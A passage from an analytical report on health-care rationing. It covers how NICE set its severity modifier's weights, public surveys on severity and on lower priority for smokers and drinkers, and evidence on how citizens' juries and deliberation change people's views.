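NICE did not derive the weights or the cut-offs from a survey. Its aim was for the new rule to cost the NHS no more than the old one, so that patients elsewhere would lose no more than before. Analysts took 364 past decisions, calculated the shortfall in each, and looked for cut-offs and weights that would produce the same average weight as the end-of-life rule had. Figures from a slightly larger set of 464 decisions show how this works. The old rule gave a weight of up to 1.7 to 17.5% of them, and the new one would have given 1.7 to 8.2% and 1.2 to 29.3%:

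old average = (0.175 × 1.7) + (0.825 × 1) ≈ 1.12

new average = (0.082 × 1.7) + (0.293 × 1.2) + (0.625 × 1) ≈ 1.12

Many other combinations would pass this test. A single weight of 1.3 for 40% of decisions, for instance, also gives an average of 1.12. The calculation limits how much extra weight NICE can give out but does not determine who should get it. It also starts from the old total, which came from a rule with little evidence behind it. NICE called the design pragmatic, and could not have introduced a costlier one without the health department's agreement.

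Whether the change was neutral depends on how one counts. NICE counts decisions, and treats a drug for a few hundred patients the same as one for many thousands. On this basis, the average weight was 1.122 under the old rule and 1.125 in the 91 decisions made under the new one up to July 2024. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) counts appraisals, some of which contain several decisions. When NICE counted this way, the average fell from 1.157 to 1.102. NICE defends its own method because it designed the rule on the same basis. That is a fair reply about whether the rule is working as intended, but it doesn't show that the NHS is spending the same amount.

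The modifier spread the extra weight more widely. It applied to 35% of the 91 decisions, compared with 18% under the old rule, and some of the newly eligible drugs treat conditions such as cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D. Drugs for dying patients usually get less extra weight than they used to. NICE staff judged that 22 of the 91 decisions would have met the old criteria. Seven of those received the full weight of 1.7, 14 received 1.2, and one received no extra weight. NICE still approved 20 of the 22.

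Before the rule came in, drug companies and other stakeholders objected that its cut-offs were too high and its top weight too low, according to NICE's *Methods proposals second consultation response*. The charity Breast Cancer Now has since argued that the rule blocks access to drugs that extend life. The Office of Health Economics (OHE) considered the new rule an improvement, but pointed out that it shares the old one's main weakness, which is that there is little evidence that it matches what the public wants.

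### Two surveys with opposite results

OHE researchers then tried to supply that evidence. In *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2026) report a person trade-off with 990 respondents, in which patients with different shortfalls competed with patients who would lose only 20% of their future health. The median value of a health gain rose quickly as the shortfall grew, then levelled off at about 1.7 once patients were losing 65% of their future health. In a separate task, respondents said where "severe" and "very severe" should begin:

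| | Public's cut-off | NICE's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | about 50% | 85% |
| Very severe | about 65% | 95% |

The public's top weight was therefore about the same as NICE's, but the public and NICE differ on how ill a patient has to be to receive that weight. The researchers could not make the same comparison for absolute shortfall, because NICE discounts its cut-offs and they did not discount theirs.

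OHE first published the work as a consulting report, *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, which ABPI commissioned and paid for. ABPI's members would gain from lower cut-offs, which is a good reason to want an independent team to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Hayes and colleagues also call for further research.

Their result is also hard to turn into a rule. The average NICE decision since 2022 has concerned a condition with a proportional shortfall of 64%, so a weight of 1.7 from 65% upwards would probably apply to a large share of new drugs. The money for these drugs would come from other patients' care, and some of those patients are very ill too. If they also face a shortfall of 65%, then by the public's weights each QALY they lose should count 1.7 times as well, and the two weights cancel out. An agency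 that weights only the gains from new drugs assumes that the patients who lose care are in fairly good health.

A Norwegian study casts doubt on whether people want to favour the worse off at all. Torjusen, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off?*, suspected that earlier surveys were misleading because their designers assumed that everyone values health states alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey's designers think one treatment raises very ill patients from 0.2 to 0.4 and another raises healthier patients from 0.6 to 0.9. A respondent who chooses the very ill patients seems to be giving up 0.1 of a QALY a year to help people in greater need. But if she thinks the first treatment takes patients from 0.1 to 0.5, she is choosing what she sees as the larger gain.

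To avoid this problem, the researchers interviewed 606 adults face to face and first had each person value the health states in a time trade-off. They then used these values to construct four choices for each person between a worse-off group that would gain less and a better-off group that would gain more. The size of the gain influenced people's choices, but how ill the patients were at the start did not. When the gains were equal, respondents slightly favoured the better-off group.

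The method is an improvement, but the sample was weak. The researchers recruited people through social media and community groups, got too many who were young, female or highly educated, and excluded 22% because their valuations were unusable. They also asked only about quality of life, although lost years of life make up much of the shortfall that NICE measures. The study therefore challenges the older evidence on severity, which NICE relied on in 2021, more than it challenges the survey by Hayes and colleagues.

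### The 2025 dialogue

NICE's dialogue with 30 members of the public was better for finding out why people disagree. Most participants accepted from the start that severe conditions deserve some extra weight. They became more cautious when the organisers used LEGO bricks to demonstrate opportunity cost, but their reasons differed. Some now wanted the NHS to get the most health for its money, while others thought it unfair for people to miss out because their illness was less severe. Participants were also surprised that NICE doesn't know which services lose money when it approves a drug, and some doubted that it could make an ethical decision without knowing this.

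In the third workshop, 24 participants gave priority scores to four imaginary treatments:

| Condition | NICE's weight | A common reason for the score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1.7 | It affects babies and young children | 8.0 |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.2 | The treatment was close to a cure | 7.6 |
| Asthma | 1 | It affects millions of people | 7.0 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 1.2 | The drug added two months of life, mostly for people over 70 | 4.9 |

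The asthma treatment scored much higher than the pancreatic cancer treatment, although only the cancer is severe enough for extra weight. The scores do not show that participants thought severity unimportant, because the treatments also differed in how well they worked. A QALY calculation already accounts for effectiveness, since two months of extra life is a small gain whatever the weight. Many participants suggested that NICE should reserve the severity modifier for highly effective treatments, but this would count effectiveness twice.

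Most participants opposed giving extra weight to treatments that extend the lives of older people who are near death. They thought that these patients had already had a fair chance at a long life, that a few more weeks or months were poor value, and that many patients would prefer palliative care. They did not object to spending money on dying patients' comfort. But the organisers never defined "end of life" or discussed the old rule's limit of 24 months, so the finding is little evidence of how participants would judge the case of a 45-year-old with incurable cancer. The group also could not check its belief about what dying patients want, because the organisers had decided that recruiting people at that stage of an illness would be impractical and unethical.

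Participants found NICE's weights of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary, along with the cut-offs for applying them. This was a reasonable reaction, given how NICE arrived at them. Some suggested a sliding scale, which would at least remove the jumps at the cut-offs. At present, if a drug costs £45,000 per QALY, a rise in proportional shortfall from 0.94 to 0.95 cuts its weighted cost from £37,500 to about £26,500.

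Participants also worried that drug companies would set their prices to take advantage of the modifier. This worry was reasonable, because a company that knows its drug will get a weight of 1.7 can charge 70% more for the same health gain and still meet the threshold.

They disagreed on whether to lower the cut-offs. Those in favour wanted more kinds of illness to qualify, while those against worried that other patients would lose out and thought the modifier should be for exceptional cases. NICE acknowledges that this is somewhat at odds with the OHE survey. Many more of them supported giving extra weight to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe.

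### The study due in 2027

NICE responded that it planned no immediate changes to the modifier. It proposed to look into whether the modifier could cover prevention or take account of age, carers and pressure on the NHS. It also supported more research into who loses out when spending on new treatments rises.

The dialogue could not have produced new weights because, according to NICE's account of the methods, such discussions can show whether people think the numbers are too high or too low, but not what they should be. NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger stated preference study to investigate that. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) reports that the main phase began in January 2026 and that the final report should be ready by the end of 2027, almost six years after the modifier came into force. The study will survey a large, representative sample of the English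 public, and NICE wants it to examine whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 fit the public's values or whether others would fit better. It will also include interviews or other qualitative work to help explain the answers.

NICE has said that it will consider the results alongside other evidence and questions of policy and feasibility. Researchers who advised it on the design recommended using several methods, because each has its limitations, and aiming for broad agreement between them instead of a precise number. This is sensible, given how far the existing surveys diverge. But the modifier needs exact weights and cut-offs, so NICE will still have to choose them from whatever range the study supports.

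## Asking about personal responsibility for illness

NICE is checking its severity weights against public opinion, but it has been less willing to follow the public on illness that patients may have brought on themselves. In its 2005 principles on social value judgements, it rejected giving these patients lower priority, unless the cause of the illness affects how well treatment works. Many people would give them lower priority in other cases too, and some doctors have done so. The Independent's *Should those who abuse their bodies pay the price?* describes the case of Harry Elphick, a 47-year-old with a heart condition who smoked 25 cigarettes a day. In 1993, consultants at a Manchester hospital told him that they did not test smokers to see whether they needed bypass surgery. He quit, but died a week before he was due to see the doctors again.

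### Waiting longer, coming second or paying more

Support for penalising smokers and drinkers seems to depend on the penalty. *Heavy drinkers given low rating in treatment 'pecking order' poll* (Hall, 1994) reports a Gallup poll in which most of the 1,000 respondents would not send anyone to the back of the queue for a self-inflicted illness. *Who Shall Not Be Treated* (Rogge and Kittel, 2016) analyses 36,199 people's answers to a question about a heavy smoker and a non-smoker who are equally sick and need heart surgery. Respondents could put either patient first or refuse to choose on the basis of smoking. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* (Winkelhage and Diederich, 2012) cites a German survey about charging some people more for medical care.

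| Penalty | Where | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers wait longer | Britain, 1994 | 25% |
| Heavy drinkers wait longer | Britain, 1994 | 32% |
| A heavy smoker has surgery after an equally sick non-smoker | 28 countries, 2011 | 42% |
| Smokers pay more | Germany | 68% |
| Heavy drinkers pay more | Germany | 71% |

These surveys come from different places and decades, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference. But in another German survey, which Rogge and Kittel cite, only 49% of respondents would let lifestyle affect treatment decisions. People seem more willing to charge smokers than to delay their care.

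The 42% also combines very different national results. Support was 78% in the Philippines and just under 19% in Russia, and more than half of respondents in Britain and the United States put the non-smoker first. In the same survey, 46% supported treating a 30-year-old before a 70-year-old, and 40% supported treating the parent of a young child first.

Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to put the non-smoker first (25% against 47%, after adjustment for other differences). Self-interest is the obvious explanation, though smokers may also know better how hard it is to stop. Self-interest doesn't explain the answers on age, since people over 70 were slightly more willing than others to put the younger patient first.

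People can object to rationing and still rank patients by blame. In ComRes' *Addaction World Hepatitis Day Poll* (2016), 79% of 2,097 British adults agreed that the NHS was wrong to restrict treatment for life-threatening conditions. When they were then asked to rank four causes of liver disease by priority for treatment, a third said all four should have equal treatment, but 56% put inherited disease first, 7% put alcohol first, and 45% put injecting drugs last. At least 46% of the sample must therefore have both opposed restrictions and ranked patients by cause.

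### Donor livers and alcohol

Neuberger, Adams and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing priorities for allocation of donor liver grafts*, asked people in Britain to choose which four of eight patients should receive a donor liver. They questioned 1,000 members of the public, 200 family doctors and 100 gastroenterologists (78 of whom replied). Gastroenterologists are the specialists who refer most patients for transplants. One patient was a 45-year-old garage owner who had two young children and had drunk heavily since he was 18. Another was in prison for a violent crime.

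All three groups gave these two men low priority, and most often named one or the other as the least deserving. The researchers had said that, unless otherwise stated, every patient would probably live at least ten more years after a transplant. Taken at face value, this meant the drinker had as good an outlook as most of the others.

Respondents also chose general criteria for selecting patients. The public's top three were age, outcome and time on the waiting list. The specialists' were outcome, likely return to work, and whether alcohol had caused the disease. Only the specialists put alcohol in their top three, which doesn't fit the idea that fair-minded professionals restrain a punitive public. Some specialists may have been thinking of relapse, although the survey had a separate criterion for outcome. The cases were also short and designed to provoke value judgements.

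Being ill does not seem to make people more lenient in general. In *The opinions of patients on a liver transplant waiting list*, 25 Scottish patients waiting for a liver and 22 carers did the same exercise. Their rankings closely matched the public's, and the patients most often named the drinker as the least deserving. The eight patients whose own disease came from alcohol were much less likely to do so.

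### Blame, outlook or disapproval

Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001), in *Allocation of transplantable organs*, distinguish three reasons why someone might give a drinker lower priority for a transplant. The respondent may hold the drinker responsible for his illness, expect the transplant to fail, or think him unworthy because of how he has lived. An agency needs to know which reason people have, because doctors can check a belief about outcomes, but lowering someone's priority out of blame requires an ethical argument, and doing so out of disapproval is hard to defend at all.

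Researchers can separate the reasons by varying a patient's outlook and the cause of the illness independently. Ubel's team did this in *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation* (1999), using five versions of a questionnaire. How respondents distributed organs depended on patients' outlook, but not on whether the patients' behaviour had caused their organ failure. Respondents also gave fewer organs to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people with fatty diets, even when the drug users would do better after a transplant. Neither blame nor medical prospects can easily explain this difference, so it seems to reflect disapproval.

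In the 2001 study, however, Ubel and colleagues found that it did matter whether the behaviour had caused the illness. The role of blame therefore remains uncertain and may depend on which behaviours a survey describes.

Some answers that seem to blame patients rest on a mistaken belief about how well treatment works for them. In the focus groups reported in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, participants worried that penalising drinkers would discriminate against people with an addiction. Some avoided the dilemma by treating lifestyle as a sign of how well a transplant would work, although survival is now very similar for patients with and without such habits.

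In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 172 British adults online. About three-quarters would favour patients whom doctors expected to drink less after a transplant, but only 25% would favour those less likely to commit crimes. Respondents then read about a patient whose new liver was twice as likely to fail as another patient's. Half were told that the reason was his immune system, and half that he was unlikely to take his medication. In both versions the prediction came from an AI system that was right 90% of the time.

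When the reason was the immune system, 92% of respondents would put the other patient first, compared with 70% when it was medication. If they had wanted to punish bad behaviour, the second figure should have been higher. They may have doubted that anyone can predict behaviour so accurately, or thought it unfair to penalise a man for something he had not yet done.

### Differences by education

Winkelhage and Diederich suspected that people who succeed in education learn to think individual effort deserves reward, and would therefore favour patients who look after themselves. They had 120 people in Bremen rank 16 imaginary patients who differed in six ways, including lifestyle. A healthy lifestyle moved a patient up by about two and a half places among participants with a degree, but made no clear difference among the 28 with the least education.

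This evidence is weak because the sample was small and not representative, and Rogge and Kittel found no significant effect of education on answers about smoking in their much larger survey. Farmakas, Theodorou and colleagues (2017), in *Public engagement in setting healthcare priorities*, repeated the ranking exercise with 100 people in Cyprus, who gave lifestyle the least weight of the six features and slightly favoured patients with unhealthy habits. But if the Bremen pattern is real, a consultation that attracts mostly graduates will overstate support for penalties that fall mainly on people with less education.

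### The case for holding patients responsible

Luck egalitarianism is the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but need not compensate them for the results of their own free choices. On this view, someone born with a liver disease has a stronger claim to a transplant than an equally ill person who drank heavily. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues give two conditions for holding the drinker responsible: he knew that alcohol could damage his liver, and he could control his drinking.

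Addiction makes the second condition doubtful. Moss and Siegler tried to avoid this problem in *Should alcoholics compete equally for liver transplantation?* (1991) by holding patients responsible for leaving their alcoholism untreated rather than for having it. They proposed lower priority for patients whose livers failed because they had not obtained treatment. This standard is fairer, but addiction can also stop people from seeking treatment, and not everyone can get it.

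Cause is hard to prove as well, since genes affect who develops liver disease. Income, education and upbringing influence who smokes and drinks, so penalties would often fall on people who already have worse health. Doctors would have to investigate their patients' pasts, and patients would have a reason to lie about habits that doctors need to know about. A consistent rule would also have to cover skiing injuries and heart attacks brought on by a poor diet, which hospitals treat without asking who was at fault. (The German public was at least consistent here: 74% would charge extreme athletes more.)

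Under the harshest version of the view, people responsible for their own plight would get no help. Elizabeth Anderson, who gave luck egalitarianism its name, objected in 1999 that it would let paramedics leave a reckless, uninsured driver to die at the roadside. Its defenders can reply that responsibility is only one consideration and that urgent need may outweigh it. A milder proposal would count responsibility only when patients' other claims are equal, though it could still decide who lives. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation* discusses this proposal in the context of alcohol-related liver disease.

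Taxing the behaviour is more promising. Suppose that 100 people smoke, ten of them fall ill as a result, and each costs £50,000 to treat. A tax of £5,000 on every smoker would cover the full cost. Refusing treatment would put the entire burden on the ten who were unlucky as well as imprudent, while the other 90, who took the same risk, would bear none of it. A luck egalitarian therefore has good reason to prefer the tax. However, the tax would take a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich one's, and taxes cannot increase the supply of donor livers.

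### How liver programmes treat drinking

Professional ethics has generally rejected blame as a criterion. Neuberger and colleagues report that the American Medical Association listed patients' contribution to their own illness as an unacceptable ground for selecting transplant recipients. Transplant programmes still ask about alcohol, because a patient who returns to heavy drinking may damage the new liver. Many have required six months without alcohol before a transplant, which gives the patient's own liver a chance to recover and is meant to reduce the risk of relapse. *When demand exceeds supply*, a paper on Austria, calls the six-month period arbitrary and unsupported by clinical evidence.

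According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, alcohol-related disease is now one of the most common reasons for a liver transplant. These patients lose fewer new livers to drinking than doctors had feared, and fewer than other patients lose when their original disease returns. *Public and professional attitudes to transplanting alcoholic patients* reports that their outcomes are at least as good as those of patients with other conditions. But programmes select these patients carefully, so the results do not show that selection is unnecessary. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues describe relapse as the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant, which is a reason to consider how likely a particular patient is to drink again, but not to rank everyone with alcohol-related disease lower.

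Some current rules follow that distinction. British guidelines, which Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues quote, tell teams to select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to damaging drinking. Australian programmes exclude people at high risk of behaviour that would endanger the organ. In the United States, some centres no longer insist on six months' abstinence. *Early Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease and Desire to Donate* (Brundage, Baimaji and colleagues, 2025) notes that transplants done sooner than that have had favourable results in recent years.

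A transplant programme may require six months of sobriety for medical or moral reasons. The rule alone does not reveal which, but the programme's treatment of other patients would. If it were concerned with blame, it would hesitate over a patient who ruined his liver by drinking, even if he stopped ten years ago. If it were concerned with outcomes, it would hesitate over a patient with an inherited disease who is unlikely to take her medication.

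Moss and Siegler also worried that the public would stop supporting transplantation if many livers went to drinkers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed 2,032 Americans. After learning about transplants for drinkers who had not been abstinent for six months, 61% agreed with them, and 83% of those who said they were organ donors still wanted to be. Some of the other 17% may have had doubts already, but the possibility of losing even a few donors is a reason to keep checking. Donation did fall in Germany, but in reaction to doctors falsifying data to give their own patients an advantage.

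### Whether to ask, and what to do with the answer

An agency could follow the public's answer on whether patients' responsibility for their illness should affect their priority for treatment, and one experimental kidney algorithm has used drinking habits as an input. If the agency has already ruled out blame as a criterion, it has to decide whether to ask the public about it at all.

Leaving out the question of personal responsibility avoids inviting people to rank patients by how much they disapprove of them. It also avoids consulting people on something that is not open to change. But blame can still affect answers to other questions. Someone who reads that a patient has cirrhosis may assume that he drank, and the analyst could then mistake disapproval for a view about severity. The agency would also never discover mistaken beliefs about survival that it could correct.

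The agency could instead ask the question, leave the answer out of its rule and keep the result private. Excluding the answer is technically defensible because a choice experiment that includes lifestyle can estimate its influence separately. Keeping the result private also spares patients from news coverage of how little sympathy the public has for them. But hiding the answer gives people reason to suspect that the agency follows public preferences only when it shares them, and it fails the publicity condition of accountability for reasonableness.

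Gustavsson and Lindblom hold that majority support alone cannot justify a criterion, and so do Rogge and Kittel. Publishing the public's answer with a reason for departing from it lets other people test the reason. Suppose an agency says it ignores blame because nobody can prove what caused a person's illness. Critics could reply that in some cases the cause is clear. If the agency's real view is that need matters whatever the cause, it would have to say so and defend it. The drawbacks of publishing are that respondents may feel the consultation was a sham and that politicians gain a figure to campaign with.

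Publishing the results seems best when the agency has a real use for the data, such as checking whether a rule would deter donors, and announces in advance which answers it will not follow. If it has no such use, it would do better to omit the question than to ask it and hide the result. It should also be wary of treating a first reaction as the public's settled view, since discussion can lead people to blame patients less.

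## Letting people deliberate before they answer

A person who tells an interviewer that smokers should wait longer for treatment may think differently after talking to someone who has tried to quit. Citizens' juries give people time for such conversations. According to *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?*, the model draws partly on the "planning cells" that German policymakers have used since the 1960s, and it reached the United States in 1974. A jury usually has 12 to 24 members, who meet for three to five days, question expert witnesses, and then agree on recommendations or vote. Health agencies also run forums, panels and dialogues that follow similar steps.

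### How a jury works and where bias can enter

Whoever pays for a citizens' jury usually sets its question, which limits the answers jurors can give. In 2023, NICE asked 56 people how it should choose topics for its guidance, and gave them six criteria of its own as a starting point. Participants supported all six and added ideas of their own, but they might have produced a different list if NICE had not given them one to start from.

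Outsiders can check the question for bias. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* describes a British jury on medical records for which the researchers spent six months refining the questions. A panel of three then reviewed the questions and the witnesses' slides before the jury met. All three worked in health data or public engagement with it, so they were well placed to spot errors but perhaps less likely to notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

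Recruiters typically invite people at random and choose among the volunteers so that the jury resembles the population in age, sex and so on. Matching the population in this way does not correct for other differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. *Recommendations from two citizens' juries on the surgical management of obesity* (Scuffham, Krinks and colleagues, 2018) describes Australian juries that considered who should come first for weight-loss surgery. Organisers of the Brisbane jury wrote to 2,000 people on the electoral roll, of whom 314 were interested and 17 took part. Education also affects who turns up. In an American trial reported in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015), 79% of recruits with a degree took part, compared with 68% of those who had gone no further than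 high school.

Some organisers exclude people with a personal stake. *Public perspectives on acquired brain injury rehabilitation and components of care* describes a Melbourne jury whose organisers excluded anyone who had suffered a brain injury or had a close friend or relative with one. This reduces self-interest, but it also removes the people who know most about the condition.

Witnesses can mislead a citizens' jury without saying anything false. One safeguard is to tell jurors which witnesses are taking sides. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* describes juries in which a family doctor and an official from the data protection regulator gave neutral background, while other witnesses argued openly for research use of records or for more control by patients. Balance is harder on rationing, because a patient can tell the jury what a new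 drug would mean to her, but organisers can't call the unknown patient whose operation the same money would have paid for.

The choice of examples can also affect people's views. Some participants in NICE's 2023 dialogue at first resisted the idea that health inequalities exist. Their views shifted when they discussed case studies that made the effects of inequality clear and focused less on its causes. They may have learned something, or the organisers may have found a more persuasive way to present the subject.

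Facilitators keep the discussion going and stop a few people from dominating it, but they can also steer it. The Melbourne organisers hired a facilitator with no experience of brain injury. By contrast, *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* describes a Canadian jury on drugs for ultra-rare diseases whose exercises were run by seven researchers who had worked on rare diseases. Good facilitation seems to prevent domination. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* reports that participation was well spread in 47 professionally run groups in Michigan.

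At the end of a deliberation, pressure to reach a consensus can hide dissent, while a vote can make a small difference look decisive. *Engaging the public in healthcare decision making* (2016) describes a Queensland jury of 22 people that considered crowded emergency departments. If a jury of that size splits 12 to 10, two people changing sides would reverse the result. Asking each juror to answer privately before and after the discussion at least shows how many changed their minds.

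The organisers then write the report and decide which arguments to include and how much agreement to claim. In the Dutch forum discussed below, observers summarised each day's discussion and asked participants to check the summary the next morning.

### Ten groups in York

The best-known evidence that discussion changes answers about rationing is Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson's *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (1999). They wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen patients of two general practices in York. Of the 207 who agreed to take part, 60 attended, in ten groups of five to seven. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, for about two hours. The researchers moderated but supplied no new information, because they wanted to see what people would conclude from talking and thinking.

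Participants filled in a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and again at the end of the second:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower priority for smokers | about half | 32% |
| Lower priority for heavy drinkers | about half | 37% |
| Lower priority for people largely responsible for their own illness | 28% | 35% |
| Equal priority whatever the patient's characteristics | 10% | 18% |

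(The final figures for smokers and heavy drinkers are calculated from the separate results that Dolan and colleagues give for participants who smoked and those who did not.)

The questionnaire covered 21 characteristics, including age and disability. Participants moved from favouring or penalising a characteristic to giving equal priority 105 times, and in the opposite direction only 17 times. They also became less hostile to health service managers and less keen on giving the public more say. Dolan and colleagues think the participants had realised how complicated the choices were.

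The results on blame are less clear than the usual summary of the study suggests. Participants became more lenient towards smokers and drinkers, but not towards the broader group of people responsible for their own illness. On the general question, nine people switched from equal to lower priority and six switched the other way, so the small rise in support for lower priority may be chance. Perhaps people find it easier to hold a principle about responsibility than to apply it to smokers after discussing why people smoke.

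People can also answer "equal priority" to avoid a hard choice, as Shah and colleagues suspected when their respondents chose even splits. The York study had no comparison group, so some people might have changed their answers simply because two weeks had passed.

### Deliberating with a fixed budget

The York participants could give one group priority without giving anything up themselves. Choosing Healthplans All Together (CHAT), an exercise associated with the American physicians Marion Danis and Susan Goold, requires players to give up some benefits to get others. They design a health insurance plan by placing 50 pegs on a board, each worth about 2% of the premium. They then spin a wheel and draw cards describing illnesses to see what their plan would cover. They do this alone, in threes, as a whole group, and then alone again.

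*Will Insured Citizens Give Up Benefit Coverage to Include the Uninsured?* (Goold, Green and colleagues, 2004) reports on the use of CHAT with 29 groups in Minnesota. Players could spend two pegs to insure all the state's uninsured children, or four to insure uninsured adults as well. Before the discussion, 54% of players spent at least two pegs on covering the uninsured, and afterwards 66% did. All 29 groups chose to cover children, and 22 also covered adults.

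Only 41% of players made the same final choice about the uninsured as their group had, although 89% were willing to abide by the group's plan as a whole. The instructions may explain part of the gap, since groups chose for their community and individuals for their own families. The sample was also unusual in that 97% of players had insurance, so the people with the most to gain were almost absent.

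In Switzerland, Hurst, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Swiss-CHAT*, ran a version with 175 people in 12 groups. Here some of the changes did not last:

| Choice | Alone, before | As a group | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest level of cover for rehabilitation | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| No more than current cover for problems that affect quality of life but aren't badly disabling | 42% | 74% | 54% |

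Many members seem to have gone along with the decisions about rehabilitation reached in group discussion without being persuaded, but more of the change on quality of life lasted.

The Swiss exercise also reduced the share of people with a middle position on whether it is reasonable to limit what insurance covers, from 37% to 25%. The share who agreed rose from 18% to 28%, while the share who disagreed stayed at about 45%.

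### The Dutch citizens' forum

In autumn 2017, 24 Dutch citizens spent three weekends discussing what basic health insurance should cover, as Bijlmakers, Jansen and colleagues describe in *Increasing the Legitimacy of Tough Choices in Healthcare Reimbursement*. The organisers recruited them from a market research panel, choosing three people from each of eight groups with different attitudes to life. The citizens considered eight cases, from braces for teenagers to an expensive drug for a rare, life-threatening disease, and questioned an ethicist, a health economist and a former member of the committee that advises on coverage.

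The forum's participants came up with 16 criteria and almost unanimously rejected age limits on treatment. They generally agreed to cover the rare-disease drug despite its cost. But they disagreed about which criteria mattered most, and struggled to judge treatments that did well on one criterion and badly on another. Weight-loss surgery works, for example, but some participants thought patients should take responsibility for losing weight.

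Reckers-Droog, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting*, measured participants' views before and after the panel and found three main viewpoints each time. People who saw health care as a right became less opposed to setting priorities and more willing to consider costs. A viewpoint that favoured younger patients and those with families disappeared. A new one emphasised cost-effectiveness and accepted that a patient's age could count, so the near-unanimous vote against age limits did not mean everyone thought age irrelevant.

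To find out why people changed their minds, Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues interviewed eight of the 24 participants before and after the forum, as reported in *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (2020). At first, some thought the budget could cover all basic care, or that it could if the government spent less on other things. Afterwards, all eight accepted that it could not cover everything. They mostly credited other participants' arguments and experiences, but five also credited the experts, especially for changing how they thought about cost.

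This could be learning or steering. The Dutch health care institute, which advises the minister on coverage, had its own experts check the information on each case. Several of its past decisions had been unpopular, and the forum was partly meant to increase public support for such decisions. The ranking exercise on the last weekend also started from the premise that insurance cannot or need not cover everything. Budgets are limited, so participants who learned this were better informed. But the size of the budget is a political choice, and a group that hears only about living within it has less reason to question it.

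### Comparisons with people who did not deliberate

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of reading the material or answering the same questions twice. Carman and colleagues therefore assigned people at random to deliberate or only to read, though they broke with random assignment for some late recruits. The 961 people who deliberated used one of four formats, from a single two-hour meeting to a 20-hour panel. The other 377 read the same background material at home. The topic was whether society should ever limit patients' and doctors' freedom to ignore medical evidence, which is related to rationing but less painful.

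Reading alone raised the share of correct answers on a knowledge test by 8 percentage points, deliberation raised it by 12, and the 20-hour panel raised it by 17. Attitudes changed much less. Deliberation had a clear effect on only two of the six attitudes measured, with average shifts of about 0.1 and 0.2 on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on answers about a hospital quality case that every group discussed.

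Yet participants in all four formats gave high ratings when asked how much the experience had affected their opinions. Either the questionnaire missed some real changes or people overestimate how much a discussion has changed them. If people do overestimate this, the Dutch interviews should be treated with caution, because they relied on people's own accounts.

Other controlled and small-scale studies also had mixed results. In *Does deliberation make a difference?*, Abelson, Eyles and colleagues (2003) compared different amounts of deliberation about a community's health goals. They concluded that more deliberation may make people more open to changing their views but can also entrench those views. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a small panel scored states of health and changed only 16 of its 441 answers after discussion. People may have less to learn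 from each other about how bad an illness would be than about who should be treated first.

### Whose view deserves weight?

Defenders of citizens' juries think an answer is worth having only if the person giving it understands the question. *Harnessing the potential to quantify public preferences for healthcare priorities* (Whitty, Burton and colleagues, 2014) cites the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that ordinary polls merely model the public's ignorance. Most voters have little reason to study a policy they cannot influence. Jurors have time to study it and some prospect of being heard, and they must give reasons to people who may disagree. Carman and colleagues add that a jury can show policymakers what a better-informed public might say.

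Critics reply that jurors stop resembling the public they were chosen to represent. After three weekends with a health economist, a juror may accept limits that still outrage her neighbours, who will be subject to them too. This is a serious problem if the agency wants to predict how the public will react, but a jury meant to show what people would think with better information is supposed to differ from the public in this way.

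That defence works only if jurors changed their minds because of facts and arguments that would also move other people. One Dutch participant said that bonding with the group had made others' opinions seem more reasonable. Such feelings may help people listen, but they give the public no reason to accept the group's conclusions. Organisers' influence poses a similar problem. According to *Changing Hats*, a publication by the British public participation charity Involve, those who commission and design these events have "enormous influence" over whether they are legitimate.

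The evidence that groups push their members towards one view is weaker. In Carman and colleagues' trial, the group a person belonged to usually explained less than about 2% of the variation in outcomes. Dolan and colleagues found that people who changed their views were spread across the ten groups, with no sign that particular groups had pulled their members in one direction. The Swiss results suggest that group pressure can affect a joint decision, which is a good reason to record individual answers afterwards.

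The objection about sample size is the hardest to answer. Even with a perfect random sample, a 50% result would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for 24 people and about 13 for 60. An agency could not use results this imprecise to decide whether to give severe illness a weight of 1.2 or 1.7. A near-unanimous result is less likely to be due to chance, but a second jury with different witnesses could still disagree.

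### Combining a jury with a survey

Whitty and colleagues propose combining juries with discrete choice experiments. Jurors would complete an experiment before and after their discussions, and a large sample of the public would complete the same one. The discussions would provide the reasons for people's preferences, and the experiment would measure how strongly they hold them. But a jury is barely large enough for such an experiment, because a common rule of thumb requires at least 20 respondents and many researchers want far more.

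Australian researchers compared 28 members of the juries on weight-loss surgery with 21 people who had volunteered but did not serve, and with 1,994 members of the public. Everyone chose between pairs of patients who differed in seven ways, such as age, weight and time on the waiting list. All three groups considered broadly the same things important, and their answers were similar to the juries' recommendations.

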